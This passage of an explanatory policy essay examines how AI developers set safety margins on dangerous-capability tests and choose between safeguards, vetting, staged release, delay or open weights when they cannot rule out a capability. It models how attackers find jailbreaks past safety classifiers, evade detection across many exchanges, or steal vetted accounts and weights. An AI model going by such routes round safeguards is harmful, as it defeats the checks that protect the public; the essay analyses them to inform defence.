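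On a harder test with practice networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and extra training in hacking did little to fix them. Later models got much better at this kind of work, as AISI's results on simulated attacks show. But this progress doesn't improve the copies of gpt-oss people have already downloaded, except where a better scaffold can make up for the weakness.

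### How large should a safety margin be?

A company can base its safety margin on how much past models have improved after release. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times.

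Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, so 1% would be about $500,000. Some techniques cost less than 0.01%, or about $5,000. These figures exclude skilled labour, and an attacker also needs a model they can fine-tune.

To set a margin in percentage points, the company has to know how its test scores rise with training compute. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, about 200 times more compute raised a score on a mathematics test from 52% to 72%. If every doubling adds the same number of points, a technique worth $g$ times more compute adds

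$$20 \times \frac{\log g}{\log 200}$$

points. For a company that considers a model dangerous at 50% on such a test, the margins would be:

| Expected gain after release | Margin | Company acts at |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times more compute | 6 points | 44% |
| 20 times more compute | 11 points | 39% |
| Both, if they combine fully | 17 points | 33% |

The last row is probably too cautious, because Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining several techniques adds less than one would expect from their separate effects. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy would have covered a fivefold gain but not a twentyfold one.

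A company can also build the margin into its pass marks. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic's early policy counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and counted a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

The extrapolation should cover an attacker's greater spending, and the margin should cover better techniques that appear later. In the worked example, the 48% forecast already allowed for an attacker who spends $50,000 with today's techniques. Some of the gains in the 2023 review came from generating many more answers, which mostly depends on spending, so a company that also included those gains in its margin would count the same spending twice. Even a 6-point margin would lead the company to treat the model in the example as dangerous.

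The 2023 figures are a rough guide at best. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and researchers who publish a technique tend to choose tests on which it does well. One calculation produced a 1.2-million-fold gain, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. Many of the techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, are now standard, so a competent evaluator's results already include their effects.

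More recent results suggest that large gains are still possible, at least on computer tasks. AISI's sevenfold increase in time horizons came from a larger budget alone, and a better scaffold can also raise scores substantially.

The company could build a better history from its own models by retesting each one six months after release, using the best techniques then available, and recording the improvement. Suppose the last five models gained 4, 6, 7, 9 and 15 points. A 15-point margin would have been enough for all of them. If the next model is like the others, it has a one-in-six chance of gaining more than any of them and exceeding the margin. With 19 past models, the chance of exceeding the largest past gain would fall to one in twenty. But newer models have gained more from extra computing, so the next model may not be like the others, and the company should probably set its margin above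 the largest past gain.

### Is any margin justified without data on attackers?

Critics can fairly object that all these figures measure researchers' gains rather than attackers'. Many criminals make little effort to get the most out of a model, so a 15-point margin might be far too large for them and lead a company to restrict a harmless model. A state might find a technique that it never publishes, and 15 points might then be far too small. Without data on attackers, the company can't show that a 15-point margin is better than one half or twice that size.

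A company can at least check a stated margin and revise it. If the company allows for a gain of 10 points and a retest six months later finds a gain of 14, the margin was too small. The company can then use a larger margin for its next model and, if the current model is closed, tighten that model's safeguards. It couldn't check a vague promise of caution or a vague attacker profile in this way.

Companies also have some data on attackers. When they ban an account for hacking, they can often see the prompts and tools the person used. They could run the same setup on their own practice networks and compare its success rate with what their evaluators achieved before the release. If the attackers' setup does better, the difference directly measures how far the evaluators fell short.

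This works only for attackers whom companies catch, and a retest with public techniques would miss a state's private techniques. Revising the margin also comes too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so its developer should start with a larger margin.

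## What do developers do when they cannot rule out a capability in time?

A company may still not know whether its model is over a capability threshold when the planned release date arrives, even after extrapolating from its tests and adding a safety margin. It can then treat the model as dangerous, limit who can use it, release it in stages, delay it, or release it anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons.

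### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any earlier Claude model, though it hadn't established that the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to CBRN weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such weapons.

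Anthropic also found that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. A testing period that was long enough for weaker models may therefore be too short for the first dangerous one.

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed the stronger protections if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below". This is a good rule for short evaluations because a company that runs out of time has to add safeguards, so it can't avoid them by testing less.

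The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' messages and Claude's replies and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and made the model's weights harder to steal. The classifiers would sometimes block harmless requests from legitimate users, but vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic said it was still unsure, among other things, how long an attacker would need access and how many potential attackers there were.

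OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run programs for its user. It treated the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the product could do this, but it activated the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

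A company doesn't have to think a model is probably dangerous to justify such a precaution. Suppose the safeguards would cost legitimate users $20 million in blocked work, and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model really is over the threshold. If $p$ is the chance that it is, the safeguards are worth their cost when

$$p > \frac{20}{1{,}000} = 2\%.$$

A delay that cost users $500 million and prevented the same harm would be worthwhile only if $p$ were above 50%. A short evaluation that leaves a lot of doubt can therefore justify a cheap precaution more easily than an expensive one.

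### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its next threshold, which concerned substantial help to "moderately-resourced state programs". But it wrote that the rule-out was less clear than it would like, and that a clear one "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Zhang describes this as an admission that Anthropic could not confidently rule out such help. That is slightly stronger than what the company wrote, since it did reach a judgement, though with "a substantial degree of uncertainty".

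Part of the problem was that the automated tests had become too easy. Most of Anthropic's tests were designed to show that a model was below a threshold, so a high score didn't prove that the model was dangerous. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to exceed the lower limits on all six of the company's short computational biology tasks, so those tasks could no longer help rule out a capability.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on experts and uplift trials. In one trial, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the result would cross its threshold only if the difference was significant and some participants fully succeeded. Expert graders didn't broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to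 succeed.

In the other trial, people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures in a virology protocol. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 would be an important signal of increasing capability. This time, after consulting experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8 because even a few critical failures can ruin a protocol in a real laboratory. The argument is reasonable, but the timing was awkward because two months later the group using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, below the old threshold but well above the new one.

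More time would have helped with some of this. The US government's testing institute had only one week with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's evaluators used the model itself to fix their testing software "under time pressure", and the company warned that hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand.

But a longer evaluation wouldn't have solved the main problem, which was working out which scores were dangerous. Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of the attackers and of which capabilities mattered to them, partly because it couldn't access restricted information.

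The decision is also hard to reconcile with the rule Anthropic had applied to Opus 4. If the company could not rule out the capability as clearly as it wanted, it had hardly shown that Opus 4.6 was "sufficiently far below" the higher threshold. Yet it released the model with ASL-3 protections instead of the stronger ones that threshold would have required. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thinks the release was correct but that the process behind it is "breaking down".

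### What changed in later policies and models

Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

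For the most capable attackers, the measures Anthropic recommends to developers differ greatly from those it plans to take itself. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers couldn't reliably get past the safeguards or misuse stolen weights. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise governments on the most worrying threats. It says it can't make guarantees even for less capable attackers, because they are "continually adaptive".

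Anthropic's later system cards repeat the pattern of Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A model can therefore be below the threshold and still need safeguards against some of the attackers the threshold is about. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 on the same side of both biological thresholds as Mythos 5 in July. It did the same for Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version.

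OpenAI is in a similar position with GPT-6 Astra, having ruled out the higher biological threshold but not the highest one for hacking.

### Who does each option stop, and who pays for it?

| Option | Attackers it addresses | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the threshold is crossed and add safeguards | Those who need the company's own service and can't get past the safeguards for long | Some harmless requests blocked, more monitoring |
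| Restrict access to vetted users | Nearly everyone outside the vetted organisations, except thieves | Everyone else goes without |
| Release in stages | Those who aren't in the early groups, until the later stages | Most people wait |
| Delay | All outsiders, until they can get an equally good model elsewhere or steal this one | Everyone waits |
| Accept the uncertainty | None | None, unless the model turns out to be dangerous |

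Companies often combine these measures. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and initially gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain sensitive topics, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned these safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The fast release therefore meant that legitimate users would sometimes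 get the older model's answers to harmless questions.

On average, the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions, but those interruptions could fall mostly on a few users. If 2% of sessions were about biology and the safeguards interrupted all of them, biologists would get no use out of the new model, yet the average would be only 2%. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the range of blocked biology questions as sometimes comically broad. Users also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

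*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% two months after the launch. This suggests that most of what the original safeguards blocked was harmless. The company still barred work such as virology and toxicology, which can help both medicine and weapons. Starting strict and loosening later is probably the right order, because a company can't take back help it has given to an attacker, and wrongly blocking a biologist is easier to put right.

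Vetting shifts the burden of restrictions to people who can't pass it. Anthropic says organisations can now apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. In the hospital case, a large hospital's security team might qualify, while a small clinic with one IT worker might never apply. The criminal would have to deceive the company, steal an account from a vetted organisation or recruit someone who works there. Vetting is therefore a serious obstacle for an amateur, but much less of one for a state.

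Vetted users can also teach the company a lot about what a model can do, as defenders did when they used Mythos Preview to find thousands of software flaws. But they have no reason to attack the safeguards, so three months without incident among them is weak evidence of how well the public version's safeguards will withstand attack.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* allows a different kind of staged release, "controlled deployments", in which a limited percentage of a product's users get a model before everyone else. Meta promises to do a preliminary risk assessment before such a deployment if the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier models. A controlled deployment limits how many people could misuse the model, but it doesn't select for trustworthy users. If Meta chose 1% of accounts at random, an attacker with 100 accounts would have a 63% chance of getting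 the model on at least one of them.

Delaying a release protects against more attackers than the other options do, but it helps evaluators only if they can use the time to determine whether the model has the capability. It also keeps the model from defenders, and becomes less useful once a rival releases an equally capable model. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its current policy leaves it free to pause, but the policy no longer includes the original commitment to do so.

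Accepting the uncertainty has no immediate downside for users. It may be reasonable when the remaining doubt is small, or when the relevant attackers could do almost as well without the model. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic in effect accepted some uncertainty about state programmes while taking precautions against people with only basic training.

### What happens when a company stops relying on inability?

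Once a company accepts that its model might be able to help with an attack, it has to make a different argument:

1. The model may be capable of helping an attacker cause serious harm.
2. Safeguards will stop attackers, or the company will catch them, before they get enough help.
3. Attackers can't get the model without its safeguards.
4. Therefore the risk is acceptably low.

Anthropic has made a similar change for risks from the model itself. After Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish reports on the danger of sabotage by its more capable models, so that it wouldn't have to rely on its increasingly subjective judgements about whether a model could automate its researchers' work.

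If developers argue instead that safeguards will prevent misuse, those safeguards must withstand the same attackers over the same months. Suppose someone looking for a way past the safeguards has a 1% chance of finding one on each working day. Testers with ten days would have about a 10% chance of finding one, but an attacker with 130 days would have about a 73% chance. A short test that finds no way past the safeguards is therefore weak evidence that they will hold, just as a short test that finds no sign of a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

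The company does have one advantage that it lacked before, which is that it can keep working after the release. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers against newly discovered jailbreaks within days to weeks. If an attacker needs 100 days on average to find a jailbreak and the company closes it after 10, the attacker has a working one only

$$\frac{10}{100 + 10} \approx 9\%$$

of the time, or about 12 days out of 130. But the company has to notice the jailbreak first. If the attacker uses it quietly for 100 days before the company finds out, the share rises to half.

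Needing many exchanges with a model can also give an attacker more chances to be caught. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that AI would mostly contribute to CBRN attacks by helping with long processes that need repeated interactions. If each harmful exchange has an independent 2% chance of getting the attacker caught, someone who needs 200 exchanges has less than a 2% chance of finishing undetected, while someone who needs five has about a 90% chance. Safeguards that catch attackers this way should therefore be better at stopping a long biological project than a short request for one piece of code. They will be less effective if the attacker can open new accounts or make each exchange look harmless.

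Companies also have to apply their safeguards everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month lapse. Anyone trying to misuse the model through that route would have faced one fewer barrier, however well the filters had done in tests.

The argument is weakest for states, because they may be able to steal the model. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security measures to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. For the threshold about well-resourced teams, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security close to the fourth of RAND's five levels, but it doesn't commit to that level. If its evaluators could no longer say that a model was below the threshold, its current protections would not fully make up for that lost assurance.

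### Why are open-weight releases harder?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw access after release. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, following a US export-control directive. It later restored access to Fable 5. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep them and remove the safeguards.

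An open-weight developer therefore can't rely much on safeguards, and its evaluators' estimate has to hold for every later attacker. Let $c_t(e_t)$ be the best result an attacker can get from the model at time $t$, using the effort $e_t$ and the techniques available then. The developer needs

$$c_t(e_t) < T \quad \text{for every } t \text{ after the release.}$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone finds a technique that takes the model over the threshold. If a company withdraws a closed model after one year, the risk is 5%. For an open model, the risk over five years is about 23%.

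That calculation somewhat overstates the danger, because attackers will usually have better open models after a few years. Developers therefore often consider marginal risk, meaning how much a new model adds to what people can already get. OpenAI used this reasoning when it released gpt-oss. Zhang notes that the larger gpt-oss model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but that other leading open models did about as well.

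Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release, but it can add up across releases. If each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point compared with the previous model, each developer can truthfully say that its own model makes little difference. After ten releases, the attacker's chance is ten points higher, and none of the developers can undo the increase.

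Open-weight developers differ greatly in what they publish. DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not said which attackers worry them. Meta promises a report for each frontier model release, open or closed, including how much time and what resources its evaluators used and what access they had. Outsiders could compare this with what an attacker might have. Meta also generally tests a version of the model without safeguards, which is the version that matters most for an open release.

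Meta's framework also calls for an updated report when the company turns a closed model into an open one. Another developer could make up for a short evaluation by keeping its model closed at first. It could offer the model only through its own servers for six months, watch how people misuse it, retest it with the best public scaffolds and then decide whether to publish the weights. By then the developer would know what attackers had managed so far, though it would still have to guess what they will manage in later years. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait, and competitors might publish first.
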